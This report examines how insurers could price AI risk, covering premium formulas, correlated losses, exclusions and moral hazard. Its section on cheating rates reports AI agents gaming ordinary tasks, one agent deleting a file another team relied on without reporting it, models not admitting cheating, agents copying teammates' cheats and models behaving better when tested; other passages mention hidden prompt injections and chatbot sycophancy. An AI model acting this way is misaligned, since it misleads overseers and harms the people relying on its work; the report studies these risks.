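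AI insurers have so far had little incentive to share data, because each hopes its own will give it an advantage. Trout and colleagues reply that AI changes too fast for private data to stay valuable, but shared claims data would go out of date just as quickly. Pooling mainly helps insurers notice new kinds of failure sooner. Insurers may not hear of near misses at all unless the law requires companies to report them, and reports under the European Union's AI Act will mostly go to authorities, not insurers.

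### The pricing formula

All of this evidence feeds into a formula that Trout and colleagues describe as schematic:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Consider a bank whose agent answers customers' questions and can move money between accounts. The numbers here are invented.

Severity is the average cost of a claim. An underwriter can estimate it from claims that didn't involve AI, because bad financial advice, for example, costs a customer about as much whether it comes from an employee or an AI agent. Red teaming helps show how much more than the average a single claim could cost. Suppose the average is $20,000.

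Probability is the chance of a claim each time someone uses the agent. If evaluators find a serious error in one conversation in 2,000, and one such error in 100 leads to a claim, the chance is one in 200,000.

Exposure is the amount of use. Insurers usually estimate it from a company's size or revenue, but Trout and colleagues prefer usage records from the model provider, as some motor insurers collect driving data from the vehicle. If the bank's agent has 2 million conversations a year, the insurer should expect ten claims costing $200,000 in total.

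The next two terms multiply this figure. An underwriter might set the first at 1.3 because the agent can move money without a person's approval, and the second at 1.5 because banking errors can also bring in regulators. Good safeguards would reduce the first term. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for strong security, and engineering reports can change a nuclear operator's premium by up to about 40%.

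Accumulation loading is an extra charge for the chance that one fault hits many of the insurer's customers at once. Trout and colleagues consider it the most uncertain term. Multiplying by 1.2 for this loading brings the total to $468,000. Dividing that by 0.9, to leave a 10% profit margin, gives a premium of $520,000.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that one serious error in 100 leads to a claim. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the premium falls to $52,000. An evaluator can count errors but can't observe how many customers will notice them, suffer a loss and sue. The formula could also count safeguards twice, once when they lower the error rate in the test and again as a discount. And it leaves out the insurer's expenses, which could be large if experts have to test every policyholder's system several times a year.

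### From a cheating rate to a dollar loss

One of the clearest measured differences between models is how often their agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its own tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to make room on shared storage removed a 9,100-megabyte file that another team still relied on, and didn't report it.

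A model that cheats ten times as often shouldn't necessarily cost ten times as much to insure. If cheating accounts for 5% of a customer's expected claims, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 45%. An agent that deletes a colleague's file wastes the company's time but gives no outsider a reason to sue. The same behaviour in an agent that handles patients' records could lead to a very large claim.

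The measured rate of cheating also depends on who measures it and how. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on hacking exercises and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of all logs from a benchmark of this kind. The different denominators are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. When Kouremetis added strict instructions against cheating, the models' overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under some instructions. An underwriter would therefore need to test the model with the customer's own instructions.

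Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much narrower range. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 runs each, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. CyberScoop reports that more capable models in those tests were no more likely to cheat, so underwriters can't use capability as a stand-in for this risk. They can't rely on asking the model either, because AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

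Agents may also behave differently in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. A low score for a single agent is therefore weak evidence of how hundreds of them will behave when a company runs them together.

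Xu and colleagues try to supply the missing link between an agent's behaviour and an insurer's loss. Their method goes through the log of an agent's actions and scores each one, mainly by whether anyone could reverse it. An agent that only reads files scores zero. It then combines the score with the customer's assets and the terms of the policy:

Expected insured loss = chance of a claim × attribution × insurer's share × insured part of the loss

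Attribution is a discount for losses that are hard to trace to the agent. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss. The customer pays the first $10,000, and the policy insures the next $50,000, which is its limit. If attribution is 0.8 and the insurer bears 80% of insured losses, the insurer's expected cost is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 × $50,000, or $320.

Underwriters need this kind of calculation, but there are still no real claims to check the method against. In the simulation it cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, but the losses came from rules the researchers had written. On 5,000 real logs of coding agents, the risk score did only somewhat better than chance, ranking a log with a failure as riskier than one without about 64% of the time. Proeve had seen no public demonstration of the full process of turning a test score into an estimate of the frequency and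 size of losses, and then into a price.

In a June report described in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026), the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re makes the broader objection that current evaluations were not designed for underwriting and are unfit for it. Most benchmarks show what a model can do under controlled conditions, while an insurer needs to know how it fails, how often, and whether many customers' systems would fail together. Developers also increasingly optimise models for the published tests, which inflates scores. Models may detect that they are being tested and behave better than they would for a customer.

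Insurers may not be able to test the most capable models. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected partners. Mixides (2026), in *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*, notes that AISI had tested it and published findings. Gallagher Re still wants insurers to have wider independent access, arguing that they will otherwise charge extra for uncertainty and treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. A small developer could then pay more than a famous one even if its model is safer.

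### Dangers insurers have priced before

Insurers have sometimes priced disaster risk well with very little data. Trout reviews their record on nuclear accidents, cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism, and concludes that they do well with dangers they have recognised, even when the odds are uncertain, and badly with dangers they never considered.

Nuclear power is the best example of insurers judging risk with little loss data. According to a 1981 study, American insurers' premiums implied about one serious reactor accident in 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was one in 20,000, but a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Part of the gap may have been caution rather than foresight, because insurers charge well above the expected loss to cover rare disasters. The nuclear insurers also inspected each site and could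 add surcharges to its premium. A reactor changes little over decades, so an inspection stays useful for far longer than a test of an AI model.

Trout's evidence on cyber insurance is weaker. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced the risk well. But many victims claimed on other policies. The drug company Merck, for example, pursued a $1.4 billion claim against its property insurers, whose policies had not been priced for a cyberattack.

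Insurers had mixed results in the COVID-19 pandemic. Life insurers model pandemics and came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some thought they had excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Insurers did worse with terrorism. Before the September 2001 attacks, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. After September 2001, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

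These cases suggest that a policy's price can leave out a well-known danger. Everyone had heard of pandemics and terrorism, but the underwriters of those policies had not asked what either would cost. Silent coverage creates the same problem for AI. Researchers have warned for years about AI-assisted cyberattacks, but an underwriter who renews a factory's liability policy without asking about AI is covering such risks for free.

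An insurer can also price well overall without knowing which customers are riskier. It can make a steady profit by charging every AI company according to its size and sector, and Trout expects AI insurers to start this way. A developer's premiums would then rise with its sales, which might slow its expansion, but making its models safer wouldn't lower them. Trout argues that insurers can impose conditions when they can't set accurate prices. For instance, they could refuse to cover vendors that lack certain defences against malicious instructions hidden in documents. Underwriters would have to believe that these defences help, but they wouldn't need to know how much.

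### Why a voyage is easier to price

War underwriters had no table of past claims for Hormuz either, but they could see the attacks, they sold cover for a few days at a time, and they knew the most they could lose on a ship. AI insurers cannot observe the threat in this way, and they can only partly rely on short policies and a known maximum loss.

An AI failure may stay hidden for months, whereas a missile strike is in the news the same day. Usage records and independent tests would help insurers assess risk, but only if customers and developers agree to share them.

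AI insurers could shorten the period of cover and write policies that let them change the price or conditions after a bad result in one of AIUC-1's quarterly tests. But a hospital can't easily replace a diagnostic system each time its insurer gives notice. Liability claims can also arrive years after the harm, and a customer whose claims-made policy has ended must find another insurer willing to cover its old mistakes.

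An AI policy has a limit, so the insurer knows the most it can lose on one customer. A tanker's war policy usually covers the full value of the ship, but a $1 billion AI policy might cover only a small part of the damage from a disaster, and the premium reflects only that part. If two models were equally likely to cause a disaster, an insurer would charge the same for one that could do $2 billion of damage as for one that could do $200 billion.

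## Losses that strike many policyholders at once

A policy's limit caps what an insurer can lose on one customer, but a single defect in a widely used AI model could bring claims from hundreds of customers in the same week. Insurers call such losses correlated and the build-up of exposure to them accumulation. The risk of correlated losses can raise the price of cover more than anything an underwriter learns about an individual customer.

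Insurance works best when customers' losses are largely independent. A motor insurer can't tell which of its 100,000 drivers will crash this year, but it can predict the total closely because one driver's crash rarely makes another's more likely. Premiums from the many drivers who don't claim cover the few who do. This stops working when a large share of customers claim at once, as war underwriters had reason to fear in March 2026, when about 1,000 ships were in or near the Gulf.

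### How one failure could reach thousands of businesses

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive over 80% of what businesses pay to connect their own software to a provider's AI model, according to an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Trout and colleagues cite the figure as the three providers' share of AI deployments, but it measures spending, so a bank with a large bill counts for more than a hundred clinics with small ones. An insurer would need to know what share of its own policyholders depends on each provider, and Trout and colleagues report that nobody tracks this systematically.

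Providers can change a model for all its users at once. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter people and reinforce their delusions. Customers can also lose access to a model that works well. Anthropic's Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced its withdrawal, and it returned on 1 July. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, which models catastrophes for insurers, describes this case and counts such a withdrawal as an event that could affect every user of a model together.

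Most companies that build AI applications keep a second provider on standby. This helps if the first provider goes offline, but much less if it starts giving wrong answers, because the company has to notice the errors before it can switch.

Businesses also share the cloud services and software around the model. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that affected every agent built with it and could have leaked customers' data. Security researchers, rather than criminals, discovered most of the flaws of this kind that Trout and colleagues know of.

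Attackers can reuse a working method on many targets. Researchers have shown that a malicious instruction can spread from one AI agent to another, though no such attack has yet caused a major loss. Attackers have had more success using AI to repeat ordinary break-ins. Laux and colleagues report that in early 2026 a criminal used AI tools to find more than 600 firewalls with weak passwords, in at least 55 countries, and broke into them.

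Agents may also make each other's errors worse. In early 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an evil character and posted the results online. Bing then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again. Purchasing or trading agents could similarly reinforce each other's pricing errors. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people in the world work full-time on failures among interacting agents.

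A court ruling can cause correlated losses even when every AI system works as intended. If an appeals court ruled against a common way of screening job applicants with AI, every employer that had used it might face claims for past years, and changing provider would not help. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that RAND researchers call this "legal shock". American liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because courts changed legal doctrine in ways insurers had not expected.

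A single event can also lead to claims under several kinds of policy from the same insurer. Hinton (2026) reports in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the insurer AXA XL described four AI losses, including an outage at a critical provider, and said each would involve different policies. An insurer could underestimate its total exposure if its cyber and professional liability teams each count only their own.

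### What correlation does to capital and price

Solvency rules in the European Union and Britain require insurers to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the next year, which means being able to pay for the worst year in 200. American regulators use a different calculation.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 AI policies, each with a $10 million limit and a 1% chance a year of a claim for the full limit. It should expect ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, the chance of 19 or more in a year is about 0.7%, and of 20 or more about 0.3%. The 1-in-200-year loss is therefore 19 claims, or $190 million.

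Now suppose that 0.3 points of that 1% come from a model failure that happens once a century and hits 30% of the policies:

0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003

The other 0.7 points are still independent. The insurer still pays an average of $100 million a year, and in most years it pays slightly less than before. But the failure has a 1% chance of happening in any year, which is twice the 0.5% that the solvency standard lets an insurer disregard. When it happens, about 300 policies produce claims at once, along with a few ordinary claims, so the 1-in-200-year loss is about $3 billion.

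Premiums pay for expected claims, and capital has to cover any claims beyond those. The table uses the 8% annual capital charge from the example in the first section.

| | Independent claims | With the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims in a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $190 million | About $3 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $90 million | About $2.9 billion |
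| Yearly charge for that capital | $7.2 million | About $232 million |
| Price of one policy, before expenses | $107,200 | About $332,000 |

The price triples even though the average customer is no more likely to claim. With the shared failure, the insurer needs about $2.9 million of capital for each policy, however many it sells. With 2,000 independent policies, the 1-in-200-year loss is $320 million, so the capital needed for each policy falls from $90,000 to $60,000.

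These figures describe a severe case. A large insurer could use the same capital to back hurricane and earthquake policies, which would lower the charge. The example also assumes that the failure costs each of the 300 customers at least $10 million. If it cost them $100,000 each, the claims would come to $30 million, which the insurer could pay out of an ordinary year's premiums.

The result also depends on how often the failure would occur, which nobody knows. If the insurer estimated once in 250 years, the annual chance would be 0.4%, just below the test's 0.5% threshold, and the 1-in-200-year loss would drop below $200 million. The 12 developer-years of experience in the previous section is too little to distinguish once in 100 years from once in 250. One insurer could hold less than $100 million and another with identical policies almost $3 billion, and each could believe that it met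 the standard.

### What cyber insurers did

Cyber insurers have faced the same problem for a decade. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid malware known as NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Within hours it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug company Merck. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion, of which insurers paid $3 billion.

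Merck's property insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023 because the exclusion concerned military action and the attack had come through commercial accounting software. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

Lloyd's had already decided not to rely on the old wording. Since 31 March 2023 it has required new and renewed cyber policies in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function, and to set out how the insurer and policyholder will decide whether a state was responsible. Smaller state-backed attacks can still be insured. War underwriters drew a similar line in 1949 between limited wars and wars among the major powers.

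Later in 2023 Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that the world economy would lose $3.5 trillion over five years in a scenario where hackers disrupt a major payments system. Insurers would pay only a small part, because most of the losses would be uninsured. But the total loss is more than 200 times the $16 billion that Trout and colleagues estimate the world's cyber insurers collect in premiums each year. Cyber insurers also pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, so a few reinsurers have great influence over how much cover is on sale.

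Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) reports that AI was making attacks faster and more numerous. Unlike NotPetya, the attacks of autumn 2026 were mostly separate, and insurers can respond to a gradual rise by charging more at renewal. Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*, reports that the cyber insurer Coalition expected more fraud claims and possibly higher premiums.

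But the victims competed for the same help. Cyber insurers usually offer a hotline and a list of approved specialists to call after a break-in. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) describes how Guy Segal of the Israeli security company Sygnia realised that the company had reached its limit when a client in Asia reported a breach on 29 October. Other victims were being refused help altogether. A company that waits longer for specialists will probably lose more, so a rise in the number of attacks can also make each claim larger.

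Insurers also had to decide whether AI-assisted attacks belonged in cyber policies. The head of the cyber practice at the insurer HSB thought they did, and told Snape (2026), in *You can't really separate them*, that the two could not be separated. One practical reason, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026), is that it can be hard to prove whether a criminal used AI to write or deliver malware. An exclusion for attacks by AI would therefore be harder to apply than one for the policyholder's own use of AI, which leaves evidence on the policyholder's systems.

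### Sublimits, aggregation clauses and upstream exclusions

AI insurers control accumulation mainly by keeping limits low and excluding some risks. Trout and colleagues consider this reasonable for a new market, but too crude for one meant to provide the cover large companies need.

A sublimit is a lower limit on what a policy pays for one kind of loss. If the insurer in the example paid each customer at most $1 million for a shared model failure, the 300 claims would cost $300 million. Adding seven ordinary claims at the full $10 million each would bring the 1-in-200-year loss to about $370 million, instead of $3 billion. Each customer would have to pay the other $9 million of its loss from the shared failure.

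An aggregation clause treats related claims against one policyholder as a single claim. Suppose a bank's agent gives 500 customers the same bad advice and each loses $100,000. The bank's policy pays up to $10 million per claim and $50 million per year. The insurer owes $50 million if these are 500 separate claims, but only $10 million if they are one. If the bank must pay the first $250,000 of every claim, however, the insurer owes nothing on 500 separate $100,000 claims, so the bank will argue that they are related.

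Billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. AI errors will be harder to count because they may happen months apart and in different countries. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should state in advance what makes errors related, for example whether false answers from one bad dataset count as a single loss. Such wording would settle what an insurer owes one customer, but hundreds of customers could still claim.

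The most direct remedy is the exclusion mentioned earlier, for losses that begin in the provider's model. Insurers can write such a clause easily enough, but applying it is much harder.

If a clinic's AI assistant recommends the wrong dose of a drug, the model may have made up the dose, or the clinic may have given the assistant poor instructions or an outdated drug list. A web page the assistant read may also have contained a hidden malicious instruction. To find the cause, an investigator would put the same question to the model without the clinic's software, then check the instructions, the documents the assistant consulted and any data used to adapt the model. But the model may give a different answer the second time, and the web page may have changed or disappeared. Courts generally expect the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so if the clinic kept poor records, the insurer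 may have to pay.

The cause of a catastrophe should be easier to find than the cause of a single error. If hundreds of clinics with different software receive the same wrong answer on the same day, the obvious explanation is the model they share. The exclusion may therefore protect insurers quite well against the catastrophe they fear, while causing many disputes over single errors whose claims they could have afforded to pay.

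Insurers also need to know how much of this exposure they already have. Laux and colleagues point out that scanning a company from outside may reveal that it uses Claude, but not what it uses Claude for. Their framework sorts AI disasters into six families but does not estimate how likely each one is or how much it would cost.

### Why insurers refuse the whole class

Correlation depends on what an insurer's other customers are doing, and a careful customer can't change that. In the example, a business that halved its own chance of a failure would reduce its expected claims by $35,000, about a tenth of its $332,000 premium. If all claims were independent, the same effort would save it nearly half of its premium. The charge for correlation therefore weakens the reward for being careful, even when the underwriter can tell which customers are careful.

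Accounting for accumulation, the risk that one failure causes claims from many policyholders at once, may also lead insurers to reward the wrong choice of model. The most popular model creates the most accumulation, so an insurer that priced this risk accurately would charge that model's users more. A hospital might then pay less for insurance if it switched to an obscure model that made more mistakes. An insurer that capped the number of customers relying on each provider would have to turn away further applicants once it reached the cap, however safe their systems were.

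An insurer that uses a blanket exclusion avoids all of these calculations, but the exclusion stops or discourages safe deployments along with dangerous ones, so it fails the second of the four conditions for a gate. CSIS reports that the Geneva Association tested generative AI as a whole, rather than particular uses of it, against nine standard criteria for whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed three outright and was under strain on five more.

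Insurers may also exclude AI only after a disaster, when it is too late to prevent the harm. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide some cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. They warn that unprepared insurers would rush to exclude AI after a disaster. They estimate that $100 billion of direct damage could then lead to several trillion dollars of lost output, partly because businesses would stop using AI they could no longer insure.

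A good counterargument is that an insurer with billions at stake has a strong reason to investigate. Suppose the insurer in the example could lower the annual chance of the model failure from 1% to 0.8%. Its expected claims would fall by about $6 million a year, enough to pay for a team of specialists. American Nuclear Insurers and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, did something like this by employing their own engineers alongside the site inspections mentioned earlier. As serious incidents became rarer, nuclear insurers kept more of the risk themselves instead of passing it to reinsurers.

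But nuclear insurers covered the companies that ran the reactors, and those companies could repair what an inspector found. Most AI insurers cover businesses that only rent a model. Those businesses can't correct the model, and its provider has no obligation to let the insurers inspect it. Insurers would also share the benefit of an investigation. If ten insurers split the exposure equally, each would save about $600,000 a year, and each would prefer that another paid for the team. Insurers have overcome this problem before, as when they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. For now, excluding a risk costs an AI insurer far less than investigating it, so large exposures are likely to lead to inspections only where insurers can't easily exclude the risk or where they cover the developer itself.

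Excluding only upstream failures would let insurers sort customers better than excluding AI altogether would. Without the shared failure, the insurer in the example would have a 1-in-200-year loss of about $150 million and could charge about $76,000 a policy. A business that halved its own chance of a failure would again save nearly half its premium, so underwriters could reward the safeguards that deployers control. But insurers would then have little reason to examine the models, and a business harmed by a defective model would have to seek compensation from the developer, whose standard terms may limit it to a year's fees.

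## Moral hazard and whether insurers would make AI safer

A business that uses a model can put safeguards around it, but only the developer can fix the model itself. Insurance would therefore make frontier AI safer mainly by changing what developers do. It could also make developers less careful, because people have less reason to prevent harm when someone else will pay for it. Insurers call this moral hazard. An insurer can restore the incentive by charging careful customers less or by requiring precautions, but only if it can tell which customers are careful.

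### One safeguard, four developers

Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $1 billion, and the courts would hold its developer liable for all of it. A safeguard costing $8 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $20 million a year to $10 million, so the safeguard is worth $2 million a year more than it costs. But the developer considers only its own costs, which depend on its assets and insurance. The premiums in the table exclude the insurer's expenses and capital charge.

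| Developer | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with it | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay $1 billion | $20 million | $18 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, with $500 million in assets | $10 million | $13 million | No |
| Fully insured at a flat premium | $20 million | $28 million | No |
| Fully insured at a premium that follows its risk | $20 million | $18 million | Yes |

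The developer with $500 million is judgment-proof: it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. It can lose only what it has, so the safeguard saves it 1% of that, or $5 million. It would need $800 million in assets for the safeguard to break even. The developer with a flat premium saves nothing, because it pays the insurer $20 million with or without the safeguard.

Partial insurance can also weaken a developer's incentive to buy safeguards, but most of today's AI policies are too small to make a large developer careless. Suppose the developer that can pay $1 billion buys a $300 million policy, about the size reported for OpenAI, at a flat premium. It would still owe $700 million after an accident, so the safeguard would save it $7 million, too little to justify buying it. With a $50 million policy, the largest that AIUC offers, the safeguard would save $9.5 million, and the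 developer would still buy it.

An article in Noema points out that once damages exceed a company's assets and insurance, the company has no financial reason to care how much further they rise. The $500 million developer would lose the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $10 billion one, so it would pay nothing for a precaution that reduced the damage from $10 billion to $1 billion.

Owners can lose more than the company's assets, because bankruptcy also takes away their future profits. If those profits were worth another $300 million, the $500 million developer would break even on the safeguard. But fear of bankruptcy can discourage spending on safety too. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company that is more likely to fail from poor profits than from a lawsuit takes even less care than its limited assets alone would lead one to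 expect. A start-up running out of investors' money may be in this position.

### Trout's model

Trout starts with the care a company would take if it had no insurance. Insurance lowers that level of care through moral hazard, and higher coverage limits lower it further. The insurer's efforts to prevent losses raise it again. Insurance reduces harm only if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

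In this model, insurance can't improve the decisions of a company that already takes the right amount of care. The developer that can pay $1 billion buys the safeguard even when uninsured, so an insurer can at best preserve that choice. Insurance could make the $500 million developer more careful, because a risk-based premium for the full $1 billion would make it take the whole loss into account. But it wouldn't choose to buy that policy, because it would pay $18 million a year for insurance and the safeguard, while its expected cost with neither is $10 million.

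In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout treated judgment-proofness as the main reason to insure AI developers. A year later he concluded, to his surprise, that other problems mattered more, because the largest developers could survive any loss that private insurers could cover. They would still be judgment-proof in a bigger disaster. The money Anthropic had in October would cover 13% of a $1 trillion loss, and adding $20 billion of insurance would raise that to 15%.

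Overconfidence is one of the problems Trout now emphasises. Suppose the founders of a developer believe that their model has a 0.2% chance of causing the accident, and that the safeguard would cut this to 0.1%. They would expect the safeguard to save them $1 million, so they wouldn't spend $8 million on it. An insurer that believed the true figures were 2% and 1% would charge them for the higher risk, giving them a financial reason to adopt the safeguard. However, the founders would think that a $20 million premium was ten times too high, and would probably decline the policy. The insurer might also be wrong, since 12 developer-years without a catastrophe are compatible with both estimates. Insurers do have experience of rare disasters in other industries, and solvency rules make them plan for bad years.

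Developers may also spend too little on safety research because their rivals can copy the results. If $30 million of research would save each of five developers $10 million, none would pay for it alone. An insurer that covered all five would save $50 million in claims by funding it. Trout thinks such an insurer might fund better tests for dangerous capabilities, but not speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to its customers' current products.

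### What an insurer has to observe

Insurers have several tools against moral hazard, and they need different information for each.

| Tool | What the insurer must observe | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays first | The size of the loss | Would have to be at least $800 million |
| Risk-based premium | Whether the safeguard is in place and how much it lowers the risk | Discount must be at least $8 million |
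| Inspection and monitoring | The developer's systems, records and staff, repeatedly | Checks that the safeguard stays on |
| Condition of cover | Whether the safeguard is in place, and that it helps | No safeguard, no policy |
| Refusal | Enough to recognise an unacceptable risk | Matters only if the developer needs cover |

An insurer can set a deductible while knowing almost nothing about its customer. But a developer with an $800 million deductible on a $1 billion policy is mostly uninsured. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that deductibles are better understood as an absence of insurance than as a way of controlling the insured. Trout replies that even small deductibles can have a disproportionate effect on behaviour, and cites a health insurance experiment. That evidence may not apply to AI developers, because patients make many small decisions about whether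 to see a doctor, while a developer considering an $8 million safeguard makes one large calculation.

Risk-based premiums need to follow the risk quite closely. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for strong security, which would take at most $5 million off a $20 million premium, too little to cover the safeguard's $8 million cost. An engineering report can change a nuclear operator's premium by 40%, and a discount of that size would save $8 million, exactly enough to break even. An insurer that underestimates the safeguard's effect may therefore offer a discount that has no effect.

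Making the safeguard a condition of cover avoids this problem. But if the insurer refuses to pay because the developer had switched the safeguard off, those harmed can collect only from the developer. If the developer lacks the assets to pay, the victims may bear much of the loss.

According to CSIS, insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether their claimed safeguards exist. Some underwriters may not realise how little they know. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents.

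### The case for insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue made the best-known case for relying on insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that insurers are often better able than governments to collect the information needed to set safety standards and check compliance. In the Cato Institute version, they add that government regulators are not paid for performance, while an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money.

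Ben-Shahar and Logue give houses as one example, pointing out that most buyers can't tell whether a house would withstand a fire, a storm or an earthquake. Insurers have a financial reason to find out, and Trout notes that they have rated local building codes and pressed towns to enforce stricter ones.

Car insurers paid for a research institute that crash-tested cars long before the federal government did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. American road deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century. Trout credits insurers with part of the fall, but their share is hard to estimate because roads, medicine and traffic laws also improved.

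A study of drivers by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman gives more precise evidence. Drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were safer than average to begin with, and became 30% safer while they were monitored. This is good evidence that monitoring changes behaviour, but the study compares insured drivers with other insured drivers, so it doesn't show whether monitored drivers were safer than they would have been without insurance. On the effect of insurance itself, Trout cites work by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful.

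In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes prevent harm, but argue that most of what insurers do about moral hazard only brings risk back towards what it would have been without insurance. The safeguard example fits this argument, since a solvent developer that buys a policy with a well-designed premium makes the same decision it would have made uninsured.

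They also doubt that competing insurers will invest much in safety. Suppose an insurer spends $3 million finding out which safeguard works, and its customer installs it. The insurer could then lose that customer to a rival that spent nothing on research and can offer the now safer customer a lower premium. The customer might even decide that it no longer needs insurance.

Studies of pollution suggest that both sides are right about different risks. According to Trout, insurance seems to have reduced severe accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. For frequent, minor pollution, some studies find that insured companies became more careless, and others find a small improvement at best. He expects the worst results from national compensation funds that charge every company alike. The American oil-spill fund, for example, collects a fixed tax on each barrel, which puts companies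 in the same position as the developer with a flat premium.

### Two decades of cyber insurance

Sceptics of AI insurance rely most on the record of cyber insurers. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked, give discounts to companies that adopted them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a government could.

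Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the cyber insurance market grew without improving security much. Insurers relied on applicants' answers to questionnaires, and most set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that spent heavily on security therefore paid about the same as a careless competitor of the same size.

Competition also discouraged insurers from assessing applicants closely. Schwarcz and Wolff report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that many insurers kept using questionnaires instead of more accurate methods to avoid upsetting their clients. An applicant who faces a month of testing by one insurer can go to another that only asks for a form. The second insurer may take on worse risks and not find out until the claims arrive.

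After some break-ins, insurers' lawyers impose secrecy that leaves gaps in the insurers' own records of which safeguards the victims had. Insurers therefore lack good evidence about what to require of the next customer. Lawyers also add to the expense of a breach. A 2015 survey put the average legal cost at $1.07 million, slightly more than the $990,000 spent on detecting and investigating the breach.

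The same temptation would exist in AI. Suppose that lawyers costing $1 million a year could halve the chance that victims of the $1 billion accident win in court. Without the safeguard, the lawyers would cut the insurer's expected payments from $20 million to $10 million, but the accident would be as likely as before. The safeguard would save the same amount but cost $8 million. Once the lawyers were in place, it would save only another $5 million, so neither the insurer nor the developer would want to pay for it. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to hire lawyers and to demand symbolic safeguards that look good in litigation, such as policies and paperwork that barely affect the system.

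This is also why Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, object to the idea that insurance alone would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. A liability premium reflects what courts will make the developer pay. If courts would hold the developer responsible for only half of the harm, installing the safeguard would lower even a perfectly accurate premium by just $5 million.

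Others judge the cyber insurers more kindly. An article in Tech Policy Press says that insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks made multi-factor authentication standard. Trout says insurers have also agreed to require software that detects attacks on individual computers. Partnerships with cloud companies help them monitor customers continuously. These are real precautions, though they came long after the first cyber policies.

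The two sides also disagree about ransomware, which criminals use to lock a company's files and demand payment. Claims surged in 2019 and 2020, and insurers then doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff see the surge as proof of how little insurers understood the risk. Trout blames the COVID-19 pandemic, which moved millions of people to poorly protected home computers. The pandemic probably explains much of the increase, but not the part that came in 2019.

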